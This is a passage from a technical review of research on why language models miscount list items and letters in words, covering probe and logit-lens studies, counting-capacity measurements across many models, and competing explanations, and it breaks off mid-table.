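Ait Hou and colleagues did examine that position with the logit lens. Given a list of eleven items and the first "1" of the answer, Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability of 0.885 to "2" and 0.111 to "1". In a sample of such failures from two Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B, the correct second digit scored higher than the wrong one in the middle layers and fell below it only in late layers. This is better evidence than the probes provide that the correct count is lost in late layers, because the lens uses the model's own output layer.

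The researchers then tested whether a late MLP block was responsible for the errors. They multiplied the block's output by −0.5, choosing the layer on one half of the failures and measuring the effect on the other half. This corrected 25 percent of the errors on odd lengths in Qwen2.5-14B, 20 percent in Qwen2.5-32B, and 5.5 percent in Gemma 2 27B. Early trials on eight failures gave higher rates, about 75 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and 69 percent for Gemma, because the researchers had chosen the best layer on the same examples they used to measure its effect.

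In Qwen2.5-32B, the correction also made 182 right answers wrong while fixing 84 wrong ones. Another method, adding the difference between the average vectors for the right and the wrong count, corrected at best 28 to 43 percent of the errors in the three models. But accuracy on lists that Gemma had counted correctly then fell from 100 to 35 percent. If the late layers were only hiding a correct count, undoing their effect should fix wrong answers without making so many right ones wrong.

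### Count or length

In uniform lists, the count rises with position, so Venkatesh's probes may decode position instead of the count. The same is true of Ait Hou and colleagues' probes, because each common word in their lists is a single token.

Venkatesh's probes are especially open to this objection because they rest on only thirteen prompts. The probe tested on nine apples was trained on lists of eight and ten, so any property of the vector that changes smoothly with length would be enough to predict the count. Venkatesh notes that the probe fails on the embeddings (R² = −0.17) and succeeds after the first layer, and infers that the model computes the count there. But in these models position also enters only through attention, so length would become decodable at the same point.

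The results for the models that count correctly are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe measures how well a model can count. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B both counted ten apples correctly, but R² falls to 0.86 and 0.84 in their last layers. For lists of 3 to 15 items, this means a typical error of about one and a half apples. In Llama-3.2-1B, which answers 8, R² stays above 0.99 and the typical error is less than half an apple, so the count is easiest to decode in a model that gets it wrong. This may be partly because the Qwen models need only the first digit of a two-digit answer at this position. However, Qwen2.5-1.5B writes numbers the same way and counts badly, yet its R² is still 0.977 in layer 24.

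Attention patterns are no more reliable as evidence of what a model knows. In the list with nine apples and a banana, the last position in Qwen2.5-3B attended two to four times as much to the banana as to an average apple in 10 of 36 layers, yet the model answered 10. Venkatesh takes this to mean that the model detected the banana but could not use that information. However, an odd word among identical ones could attract attention without the model subtracting it from the total.

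In some experiments, a probe cannot infer the count from the length of the text. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), which studies a small trained model, fits a separate probe at each of three fixed positions, so the texts used for each probe have the same length and differ only in their counts. In Garcia's passages, length varies independently of the number of cats, so length alone cannot explain the R² of 0.997 that probes reached in Qwen3-8B.

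Dai and Fan give the best reply to the objection. In their mixed lists, they varied the number of target items separately from the total length. Across six models, probes predicted the count with an R² of 0.70 to 0.99 and the length with an R² of 0.37 to 1.00. The count therefore remained readable when length no longer determined it. The two probes' directions were also nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence because random directions in a space with so many dimensions usually are.

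The six models answered only 10 to 48 percent of these mixed lists correctly, even though every count was well within the range they could handle in a uniform list. The probes came within one of the true count in 43 to 86 percent of cases, and in four models this beat the model's own rate by 12 to 55 percentage points. But the probes were exactly right only 19 to 29 percent of the time, which was better than the model in three cases and worse in the other three. On these lists, some models fail to use a rough count that their vectors contain, but there is much less evidence that the vectors contain an exact one.

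Probes that Dai and Fan trained on uniform lists did not work on the mixed lists. A probe that reads a general count should have worked on both, so these probes may have been reading length instead. Models may also represent counts differently in different kinds of text. In Qwen3-8B, the count directions that Garcia found for ordinary-language and artificial prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.114.

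### Whether the readable count affects the answer

Even if a probe reads a real count, the model may not use that count to answer. When Dai and Fan edited the readable count at the last position, even correct answers almost always stayed the same. Ait Hou and colleagues tried a similar edit in cases where the model answered wrongly, but setting the value that the probe reads to the true count did not correct the answers.

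Other decodable traces of the count had just as little effect on the answer. Dai and Fan found directions along which the vectors change in a cycle of ten, following the last digit of the count. When they shifted the vectors along this cycle in the last layer, the answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the digit that the shift should have produced.

If changing the count that the probe decodes has no effect on correct answers, the model must be producing those answers from other information. A wrong answer then does not show that the decoded count was lost, because the error may be in this other information, which the probe may never have measured.

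*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but changing those vectors had no effect on the output. In the middle layers, changing the vectors at those positions did affect the output, although probes could barely read the count from them.

These results don't rule out a usable count in language models. When Dai and Fan shifted the count at the item positions, the answers of three models shifted with it. But that evidence comes from changing the vectors, not from probing them, and it covers lists the models could still count. Beyond that range, the same shift had almost no effect.

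### Lists beyond a model's counting capacity

Venkatesh's probes and those of Ait Hou and colleagues covered lists of at most 15 items. Dai and Fan also examined lists longer than a model's counting capacity, the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. They fitted linear probes at the last position, using lists within that capacity, and then applied the probes to longer lists.

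On lists within capacity, the rounded predictions were right 69 to 96 percent of the time at each model's best layer, usually an early one. By the last layer, accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower. On lists up to 20 percent longer than capacity, the predictions in the earliest layer tested rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 per added item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, they fell by 0.33 to 1.69 per added item in all six.

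At these lengths, probes gave the exact count no more than 11 percent of the time at any layer. The models' own answers were mostly wrong too, but they were right more often than the probes, so the probe results can't show that the activations contain more accurate counts than the answers.

However, the count may still be present despite the poor predictions. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen2.5-32B on lists of 3 to 10 items and applied it to lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 10 for all of them and was never right. But when they trained probes on every length except one, the probes were right more than 70 percent of the time on omitted lengths from 11 to 14. The longer counts could therefore be decoded, but not by a probe trained only on shorter lists. The weakening that Dai and Fan observed may partly have the same cause.

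The reversal in the last layer is even harder to interpret, because the vectors there no longer form a simple number line. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a related result for vision-language models. A probe that predicts the count as a single value became unreliable in later layers, while probes that score each possible count separately still worked. Training the second kind of probe on long lists would be a fairer test of whether the vectors still encode an exact count when a list exceeds the model's capacity.

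A model's vectors can contain information about the count that its wrong answer does not reflect, though in mixed lists this information is usually only approximate. The stronger claim, that a late step replaces a correct answer, has some support in particular models. The best examples are the second digits in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 27B and, less clearly, the block in layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B. For lists beyond a model's capacity, these probes provide no evidence of a hidden exact count, so a fault at the output alone does not explain why models stop counting correctly at a certain length.

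## How far models count exactly, and why they stop

Dai and Fan measured a model's counting capacity by giving it a row of a's separated by commas and asking for the number of a's as a bare integer. They started with one letter and added one at a time, tested each length once, and accepted only exact answers. A scan normally ended once the model was clearly wrong more often than right, with a ceiling of 3,000 letters.

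The first wrong answer would be a poor measure, because models often slip once and then recover. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model counted at least one longer list correctly after its first mistake. Dai and Fan therefore fitted the whole record with two success rates, p₁ for lengths up to a cut and p₂ for lengths beyond it. If c₁ of the n₁ answers up to the cut and c₂ of the n₂ answers beyond it are exact, the best rates are p₁ = c₁/n₁ and p₂ = c₂/n₂, and the log-likelihood of the cut is

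c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The capacity is the cut with the highest value, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Using two rates instead of one must also raise the log-likelihood by more than the logarithm of the number of attempts. For example, a model has a capacity of 50 if it is right at every length up to 50 except 37, and wrong at every length from 51 to 70 except 60.

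A model can't reach a high capacity by estimating. If it guessed at random among four neighboring numbers at each length, its chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths would be below one in a thousand.

### Results for 205 models

The 296 measurements cover 205 models, since Dai and Fan tested many of them both with and without reasoning. In 256 measurements, wrong answers set the limit. In most of the others, the model reached its output token limit first, which gives only a lower bound on its capacity. The median capacity is 50 and the highest is 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The table shows some of the leading models of 2026, with one small older model for comparison. The catalogue runs to about August 2026.

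| Model | Counting capacity (two values: reasoning off / on) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 / 622 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 518 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| Grok 4.6 | 226 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 / 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 / 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 / 96 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 / 51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 |

Some newer models count less far than their predecessors. With reasoning off, capacity fell from 618 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 158 in Opus 4.7 and 133 in Opus 4.8, and from 320 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92 in Sonnet 5. Larger models count further more consistently than newer ones do. Among the 103 models with a published parameter count, the rank correlation between size and capacity is 0.69.

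The length of text that models accept has grown much faster than the length of list they can count. The median capacity rose 1.6-fold, from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. The 2023 baseline is shaky because it includes only four models, but the gap also appears when 2026 is compared with 2024. The 22 models from 2024 had a median capacity of 27, so capacity has doubled since then, while the median context window has grown about eightfold.

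Accuracy falls abruptly. Dai and Fan tested ten models five more times across the range where accuracy falls, pooled the results and averaged them over neighboring lengths. Accuracy typically dropped from 80 to 20 percent within 26 items, about a tenth of the model's capacity. GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped between 205 and 216 items, and Claude Fable 5's between 313 and 345. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest drop relative to its capacity, from 93 to 134 items.

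Across repeated scans, the boundary had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 6 percent of capacity in nine of the ten models. Scans that started from short lists varied more, and a single scan could differ from others of the same model by 20 to 30 percent. A difference of that size between two models in the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

The boundary and the wrong answers around it are still distinctive enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned eight Claude names offered by a reseller, and all eight had a capacity of 460 to 480 and gave the same answers at nearly every length. The genuine models with those names have capacities ranging from 92 to 622. The operator later confirmed that all eight were the same model.

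### Missing hundreds and round numbers

When a list exceeds a model's capacity, many of the model's wrong answers differ from the true count by a fixed amount. The difference is usually one to five, but in lists of more than about a hundred items it is often 50 or 100. Other wrong answers are round numbers that the model gives for lists of many different lengths.

Gemini 3.7 Flash shows the missing hundreds most clearly. Past its boundary, 47 of its 56 answers were wrong, and 32 of those were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in 49 of the 56.

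To test whether the model drops a hundred while writing out the digits, Dai and Fan asked for the number in English words and then as four separate digits. The error persisted in 31 of 62 wrong answers with words and 42 of 58 with separate digits. When they asked for the last digit alone, the model was right in 233 of 240 cases, in lists of up to 479 items. So the model does not lose the hundred when it writes the final answer, but it may lose it while reasoning beforehand. When Gemma-4-26b answered without reasoning, its most common wrong answer was ten too low, a smaller error of the same kind.

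### Changing the symbol or the separator

A procedure that counted items regardless of what they were would work equally well for any symbol. Dai and Fan tested this with eleven combinations of symbol and separator. The table gives the capacities of six models for some of these combinations.

| Model | "a", comma | "aa", comma | "α", comma | "a", space | "a", bar | "a", section sign (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
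| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 428 | 96 | 141 | 97 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 293 | 289 | 217 | 295 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 171 | 177 | 125 | 170 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 42 | 76 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 5 | 59 | 50 | 55 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 122 | 40 | 20 | 122 | 71 |

Replacing the comma with a section sign cuts Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity to about a ninth, leaves Gemini 3.7 Flash's unchanged, and raises gpt-oss-120b's. Across the 16 models tested through online services, the number of tokens per item explains only 1 percent of the variation in capacity within a model.

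Differences between those 16 models still account for 77 percent of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, compared with 6 percent for the format, meaning the choice of symbols and separators. The rest comes from noise between scans and effects specific to particular combinations of model and format. But the 77 percent depends on comparing models with very different capacities. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, the model accounts for 39 percent and the format for 30 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's capacity of 89 therefore applies to rows of a's separated by commas, and the model may count much less far in other rows.

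### Why ten is a large number in some studies

Other studies find that models start to have difficulty at quite different lengths. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) tested five models on every multiple of ten from 10 to 100. In the naming task, a model had to say how many times a word or letter appeared. In the production task, it had to write a word or letter a given number of times. Some instructions told the model to count with visible marks, some to count only mentally, and some not to count. Others gave no guidance on how to count.

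No model was reliably exact unless told to count visibly, and errors grew with the number of items. With no advice about counting, the proprietary models made small errors, averaging 3 percent of the correct number for GPT-4.1, 5 percent for GPT-5 and 8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 69 percent. When told not to count, Llama averaged 132 percent. An undercount can't be off by more than 100 percent, so Llama's errors must include large overcounts. These probably came from the production task, where it tended to write too many items.

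Every number in the study was a multiple of ten, which favors a model that guesses round numbers. A model that can't count exactly near 70 and answers "70" would be correct at 70 but wrong at 69 and 71. Dai and Fan's scan tests every length, so it is harder to pass by guessing round numbers.

Counting can look almost solved when the lists are short. In *The Position Curse*, Qwen3.5-9B is right every time on lists of up to 20 items, well within the capacity of 35 that Dai and Fan measured for this model. The next table compares the longest list in each of several studies with the capacity of a model used in that study.

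| Study | Model | Longest list | Counting capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 2 |
| Hasani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 12 |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 16 |
| Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 20 records | 25 |
| *The Position Curse* | Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 35 |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 100 | 54 |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 | 101 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Nine items is three quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's counting capacity but less than 2 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. Experiments on a model's vectors require access to its weights, and every model with a capacity above 300 is proprietary, from Anthropic or Google. These experiments therefore cover only models that count to about 75 at most in a single pass.

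How far a model can count also depends on the kind of list and how strictly its answers are scored. Qwen3-8B failed to count ten scattered records, although it can count up to 25 letters. GPT-4.1 stops giving exact counts at 54 items, but it is still useful at 100 if an answer within 3 percent is good enough.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed several reasons why exact counting stops. Two observations help to choose between them. Accuracy falls over a range of counts about a tenth as wide as the capacity, and using a different separator between items can change the capacity severalfold.

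| Explanation | How accuracy should fall | Effect of a new symbol or separator |
|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | Suddenly, at a length set by the number of layers | Little |
| Large counts lie too close together | Gradually | Possibly large, if some symbols give noisier counts |
| Habits in choosing numbers | Unevenly, with hits at favored numbers | Possible, if habits depend on the format of the list |
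| Limited ability to carry a state along the text | Gradually, if every item adds the same risk of error | Possibly large, and other tasks should fail too |

### Too few layers

Hasani and colleagues argue that a transformer's depth limits how far it can count. They used CountScope on lists of nine items in Qwen2.5-7B, but copied an item's vectors only up to a chosen layer and let the model compute the rest. The number 1 became readable at about layer 5, and larger numbers followed in order, with 9 appearing at about layer 16 of 28. They conclude that higher layers are necessary for larger counts. (They scaled each number's probability to its own maximum, so the result shows where a number emerges and not how reliably the model represents it.)

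Nine items are too few to show how the number of layers needed grows with the count. The model would reach about 17 by its last layer if each further number takes as many layers as the earlier ones did, or about 81 if each doubling takes the same number of layers. Its measured capacity of 12 is below both estimates, so its depth might allow it to count higher than it does.

Comparing models is a better test. The table lists the six open-weight models that Dai and Fan examined, with each model's counting capacity on rows of a's when it answers in a single pass.

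| Model | Layers | Counting capacity | Items per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 36 | 1.5 |
| gemma-4-26b | 30 | 75 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 48 | 1.3 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40 | 42 | 1.1 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 52 | 54 | 1.0 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 80 | 32 | 0.4 |

The deepest model has the lowest capacity, and one of the shallowest has the highest. Six models are too few to rule out a weak effect of depth, but the results do rule out a fixed number of items per layer. Depth also doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5's capacity falls from 89 with commas to 19 with section signs, since the model has the same layers in both cases.

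Dai and Fan's transplants also suggest that running counts form early. They copied a count out of one list into another, and the model continued from it only if the copying began by about layer 8 or 9, in models of 24, 30 and 36 layers. In gemma-4-26b, the copied stretch alone was twelve items long. Running counts of at least twelve must therefore be available to later items within the first nine layers, so the model can't be using a whole layer for each item.

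The probe results are consistent with this, since probes recover the count most exactly from early layers. Probes on those layers may partly be detecting position, while CountScope needs the count in a form that the model can turn into a number. Hasani and colleagues may therefore have observed how long this conversion takes.

They also tested a practical consequence in models that count objects in images. Drawing lines that split an image into four regions raised accuracy on 10 to 20 objects from 10.0 to 50.4 percent. They see this as a way around the limit set by the number of layers. But the number of layers did not change, and counting smaller groups would be easier under almost any explanation of the limit.

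If a model can count hundreds of items exactly, depth could be what limits it only if each layer handled many items at once. The number of items per layer would then matter more than the number of layers, and would have to change with the separator.

### Large counts lie too close together

The vectors for higher counts are closer together, and Hasani and colleagues compare this spacing to a logarithmic scale, on which the distance from n to n + 1 is about 1/n. On that scale, the step from 50 to 51 is about a tenth as large as the step from 5 to 6, so the same amount of noise causes more errors at higher counts.

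Suppose a model stores the count n as ln n, and the stored value has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The model gives the right number if the error is less than half a step, or 1/(2n). Accuracy would fall to 50 percent at n = 0.74/σ, which is the counting capacity. It would be 80 percent at about half the capacity and 20 percent at 2.7 times the capacity. The drop from 80 to 20 percent would span about twice the capacity, some twenty times the typical drop that Dai and Fan measured.

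The errors of Gemini 3.7 Flash are also inconsistent with a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, 297 and 298 are close together while 197 and 297 are far apart, so a model should get the last digit wrong before the hundreds digit. Gemini 3.7 Flash instead gets the hundreds digit wrong when the last digit is right. Its reasoning text may cause this pattern, so single-pass answers could still rely on a logarithmic scale.

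Crowding would cause a sudden failure if neighboring vectors became identical at the model's numerical precision. Barbero and colleagues observed nearly this in Gemma 7B at about 50 consecutive digits. But Dai and Fan's early-layer probes showed that the vectors still change beyond a model's counting capacity.

Within capacity, a probe that slightly overestimates a count of 20 usually overestimates 21 as well, and the correlation between errors at neighboring counts is 0.94 to 0.99. Linear probes would make such correlated errors if the model represented counts along a smooth curve, whereas random noise would not produce this pattern. Later layers could correct for such a curve.

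Crowding better explains how errors grow in size. Hou and colleagues found that answers strayed further as the correct number rose. In their production task with mental counting, the activity of count-related units in Llama 3.3 70B also became more variable after about 40 items. An approximate sense of quantity seems to remain after exact counting stops, but it declines too gradually to explain why exact counting stops where it does.

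### Habits in choosing numbers

Models give some numbers more often than others. Small Llama models repeatedly answer 8 or 14, several Qwen models tend to give even numbers, and many models give round numbers for long lists. If this bias caused the limit on exact counting, models would count correctly at the lengths they give most often and miss the lengths in between. Qwen2.5-32B shows this pattern on short lists, where its correct counts fall at even lengths.

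In most of the catalogue, though, a model gets nearly every length right up to its boundary, including odd and unrounded numbers, and gives the repeated round answers beyond it. It seems to fall back on round numbers when it no longer has an exact count.

Round answers may still shift the measured boundary a little. In the catalogue, eleven measurements limited by wrong answers have a capacity of exactly 50, compared with four at 48 and four at 51. If a model stops counting exactly in the high forties but answers "50" for every list of about that length, it will be right at 50, and that extra correct answer can raise the fitted cutoff to 50.

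The spelling of numerals is an unlikely cause of the limit. Dai and Fan had seven model configurations answer in English words, and each configuration's capacity was between 0.80 and 1.28 times its capacity with digits, with a median of 1.00. The changes were within the usual variation between scans, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose capacity rose in every alternative format. This test does not rule out that a model prefers certain numbers regardless of how it writes them.

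In the small Llama models that Venkatesh tested, habits depended on the list as well, and they could explain many wrong answers on short lists. They don't explain why another model gives correct counts up to 200 and wrong ones soon after.

### Copying and other tasks that carry a state

Dai and Fan suggest that counting tests a broader ability they call task modeling, which means keeping track of something that changes at every step and that no single token records. A limit on this ability should also appear in tasks that do not ask for a number.

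Dai and Fan tested copying by giving two models a row of letters and telling them to pass it unchanged to a tool that records text. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied rows of up to 420 items exactly, compared with a counting capacity of 352. On longer rows, it left out 50 to 200 items, in round-number blocks. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 items exactly, five times its counting capacity of 89. On longer rows, it added as many as 475 extra items.

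A model needs some record of its place to copy a row of identical letters and stop at the right point. But if counting and copying relied on the same limited store, the ratio between their limits should be similar in both models, and it is 1.2 to 1 in one and 5 to 1 in the other. The results show that exact repetition also has a limit, but they don't show that counting and repetition share the same one.

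*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) reports a related failure in text-to-speech models. The models reproduced six repetitions of an item exactly in 40.5 percent of cases and 32 repetitions in 6.8 percent. They reproduced texts of matching length without the repetition correctly in 94.3 percent of cases. Identical items seem to make a model lose track of its position even when it only has to reproduce them. Repetition can't fully explain counting errors, however, because the open-weight models did worse on mixed lists than on uniform ones.

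There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit on copying. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that, for prompts of a fixed length, the share of all possible sequences that a transformer can produce falls exponentially beyond a certain output length, because its vectors have finite precision. The predicted lengths closely match measured performance. But the theorem is about the share of all sequences, so it doesn't establish whether a model can produce a particular one, such as a row of 500 a's.

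Dai and Fan tested for a shared resource more directly by having two models do another task while counting. The prompt presented the other task before the counting task, and the model answered both at the end. The table gives the average capacity over five scans as a share of the capacity for counting alone. In the control conditions, the model copied a number printed in a grid or answered a reading question.

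| Second task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a printed number | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Reading question | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Following a chain of words, each pointing to the next | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Applying a rule to a row of digits | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Applying a rule to a grid | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The only clear result is that the chain of words lowered Claude Sonnet 5's capacity from an average of 95 to between 62 and 64 in all five scans. Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped to 0.81, which is not statistically distinguishable from its 0.91 with a printed number. Earlier single scans showed large losses with the row rule in both models, but these losses did not replicate in repeated scans.

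The second task also adds text, so even the clear result has more than one interpretation. In two of three open-weight models, the control texts alone lowered capacity, to 0.78 with the reading question in gemma-4-26b and to 0.56 and 0.52 with the two controls in qwen3.6-35b. Capacity fell much less with the controls in Claude Sonnet 5, so the chain itself probably mattered in that model. The chain's effect may reflect a shared store of limited size or simply interference between the two tasks.

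Dai and Fan also had models track four objects through a series of swaps. With reasoning off, models that counted further also tracked longer series, with a rank correlation of 0.66 across 22 models. The correlation fell to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models, which means much of it comes from differences between companies.

A limit on carried state would make the failure sudden only if the risk of losing the count at each item stayed almost zero up to some length and then jumped. If the risk were small and the same for every item, accuracy would decay exponentially, from 80 percent at a third of the capacity to 20 percent at 2.3 times the capacity. That drop is again about twenty times wider than the observed one.

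If counting measures a general ability to carry a state, it should correlate with performance on long tasks. The evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Across 24 models, this length has a rank correlation of 0.83 with counting capacity, and 0.74 after controlling for an index of general capability. The correlation remains significant after correcting for the number of benchmarks Dai and Fan screened, which was 66. But adding counting capacity to the index did not reliably improve predictions of task length for models from companies left out of the fit, and there are large exceptions. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the task length rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600. METR's list did not include the later Opus models, whose counting capacity fell sharply.

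### A range learned in training

A sudden failure that depends on the symbol would make sense if models learned to count only over a certain range. The small transformers that Yehudai and colleagues trained failed this way as soon as the lists were longer than those in training.

Large models have probably seen many short rows of repeated symbols and few long ones, and more rows with commas than with section signs. A method that fits those examples could work almost perfectly up to some length and fail soon after. If the training data changed, capacity could then also fall from one release to the next, as it did in the Claude Opus line. A switch to a much smaller model is a less likely cause, because Opus prices did not change over those releases.

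This remains a conjecture, because the companies do not publish their training data and Dai and Fan did not retrain any model. One could test it by training an open-weight model on rows of up to 200 items with one separator, then measuring its capacity with several separators. If the boundary rose to about 200 for that separator but moved much less for the others, the range of the training examples would be the main limit. If it stayed near 50 despite ample training, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

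## Counting letters inside words and characters along a line

Unlike the items in a list, the r's in "strawberry" have no positions of their own. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", as Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* The model therefore receives three vectors for ten letters. To count the r's in a single pass, it has to recall how many each token contains and add the numbers:

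0 (st) + 1 (raw) + 2 (berry) = 3

The input contains none of these letter counts. The model looks up the vector for "berry" by the token's vocabulary ID, so any information about its two r's has to come from training. If the tokenizer started "strawberry" with "str", the first count would be 1 instead of 0. The total would be the same, but the model would need to have learned different facts to reach it.

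Either step can fail, and the answer alone doesn't show which one did. A model that recalls only one r in "berry" gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and a model that recalls every token correctly but leaves out "raw" gets 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. Counting the items in a list doesn't depend on their spelling, which fits the finding by Ait Hou and colleagues that items made of more tokens were no harder to count.

### Recalling how a token is spelled

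Language models can spell most tokens if they write the letters one by one. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on single tokens of at least five letters, after showing them three examples. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94 percent of the tokens without a mistake, and Amber-6.7B spelled 59 percent. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time, but accuracy fell with each later letter.

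The embeddings contain little of this spelling. In the three models with large vocabularies, a probe could read the first letter from the embedding more than 80 percent of the time but did much worse on later letters. Even the first letter required a three-layer probe, because a linear one failed. Hiraoka and Inui then probed the model while it was spelling, at the position just before each letter. The next letter became much easier to read from a certain layer onward, which in LLaMA3-8B was a little under halfway through. This sharp rise in the middle suggests that the model works out most of the spelling as it goes. Finding the letter only in the last layers would be weaker evidence, since they must contain the letter the model is about to write.

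Spelling a word out is also easier than counting its letters. A model writing the second r in "berry" needs information about only that letter, and the letters it has already written help it keep its place. Counting the r's in one step requires information about both of them at the same time.

Models learn spelling slowly because ordinary text rarely mentions the letters in a word. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained small transformers on 12 tasks that manipulate letters, such as deleting every r from a sentence, and 7 that manipulate whole words. None of the tasks involved counting. The words were random strings of four, six or eight letters, each a single token, so the transformers had to learn their spelling from the tasks. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly.

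This happened later with larger vocabularies. For a network of 45 million parameters and four-letter words, accuracy on the letter tasks passed 0.5 percent after 180,000 training steps with 8,192 words and after 260,000 steps with 16,384. Doubling the vocabulary multiplied the delay by 1.44, close to the √2 ≈ 1.41 that Cosma and colleagues expect from percolation theory. In that theory, a network learns links between tokens and letters one at a time and generalizes once enough links form a connected whole.

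A 10-million-parameter network did not reach this point in 750,000 steps. When Cosma and colleagues added a 1-million-parameter module that lets each token attend to its own letters, the network reached it in 77,000 steps. On Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 tokenizers, the network without the module never learned the letter tasks. Much larger models such as LLaMA3-8B evidently do learn to spell, so these results explain why models' knowledge of spelling is patchy, but not why a model that can spell a word still miscounts its letters.

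### Whether tokens are to blame

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. The best, GPT-4o, made at least one mistake in 17 percent of the words, and four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters did so in 63 to 74 percent.

Errors were much more strongly correlated with repeated letters than with word or token frequency. The number of letters in a word minus the number of distinct letters had a correlation with errors of 0.45 to 0.72. Models seldom miscounted letters that occurred once, but errors rose steeply for letters that occurred two or three times, and most of these errors were undercounts. The correlation between errors and word frequency was close to zero in every model, and the correlation with token frequency was at most 0.15 in absolute value. This suggests that the models did not mainly fail to recall spellings, because that should have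 caused more errors on rare words and tokens.

Fu and colleagues also compared letters that occur twice in the same token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens, and found similar error rates. They conclude that the difficulty lies in counting, not tokenization. *CharBench* (2025), a test of counting letters and finding them by position, also found that tokenization matters little and that other properties of the words correlate more strongly with performance.

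However, the comparison by Fu and colleagues leaves out the most important case, in which every letter is its own token. Models could also produce these results by only recognizing which letters a word contains and answering 1 for each. Most letters occur in a given word once or not at all, so the answers would often be right, but they would be wrong for repeated letters whether or not those letters share a token.

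In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's, adding spaces, commas or quotation marks to change how the tokenizer grouped the letters. The table shows the percentage of strings in which the model counted the a's correctly, out of 1,000 per condition.

| Format of the letters | 10–20 letters, single-pass | 10–20 letters, written reasoning | 30–40 letters, single-pass | 30–40 letters, written reasoning |
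|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separators, two to four letters per token | 30 | 46 | 6 | 2 |
| Spaces | 46 | 58 | 8 | 11 |
| Commas and spaces | 56 | 55 | 10 | 28 |
| Quotation marks and commas, one letter per token | 51 | 97 | 8 | 56 |

Once every letter is a separate token, the task is the same as counting one kind of item in a mixed list. In short strings, giving each letter its own token raised single-pass accuracy from 30 to about 50 percent, so letters being hidden inside longer tokens explains some of the errors. In strings of 30 to 40 letters, no format brought accuracy above 10 percent, so the model couldn't count that many letters in one pass even when it didn't have to recall any spelling.

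The format made a much larger difference with written reasoning. On long strings without separators, reasoning lowered accuracy from 6 to 2 percent. If the model writes the wrong number of a's for a single token, the rest of its tally is off. The choice of letter also mattered, although a's and b's play the same role in these strings. With written reasoning and one letter per token, the model counted the b's in long strings correctly 71 percent of the time and the a's 56 percent.

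These results are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues. A large model has mostly learned how the tokens in ordinary words are spelled, so adding up the letters is the harder step. In random strings, the model also has to split tokens it has rarely seen spelled out.

### A default answer in the last layers

Datta and colleagues examined the internals of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as they counted letters in words. They used 10,000 prompts in which the letter occurred one, two or three times, balanced so that guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The models did about as well as guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" to almost everything, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly whatever the word. Instruction tuning raised accuracy to around 40 percent, mostly by making models alternate between "1" and "2". Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did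 no better than models of 2 to 3 billion.

Probes could nevertheless read the counts. Datta and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each letter and tested it on words and tokens that it had not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy depended on the position:

| Position | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
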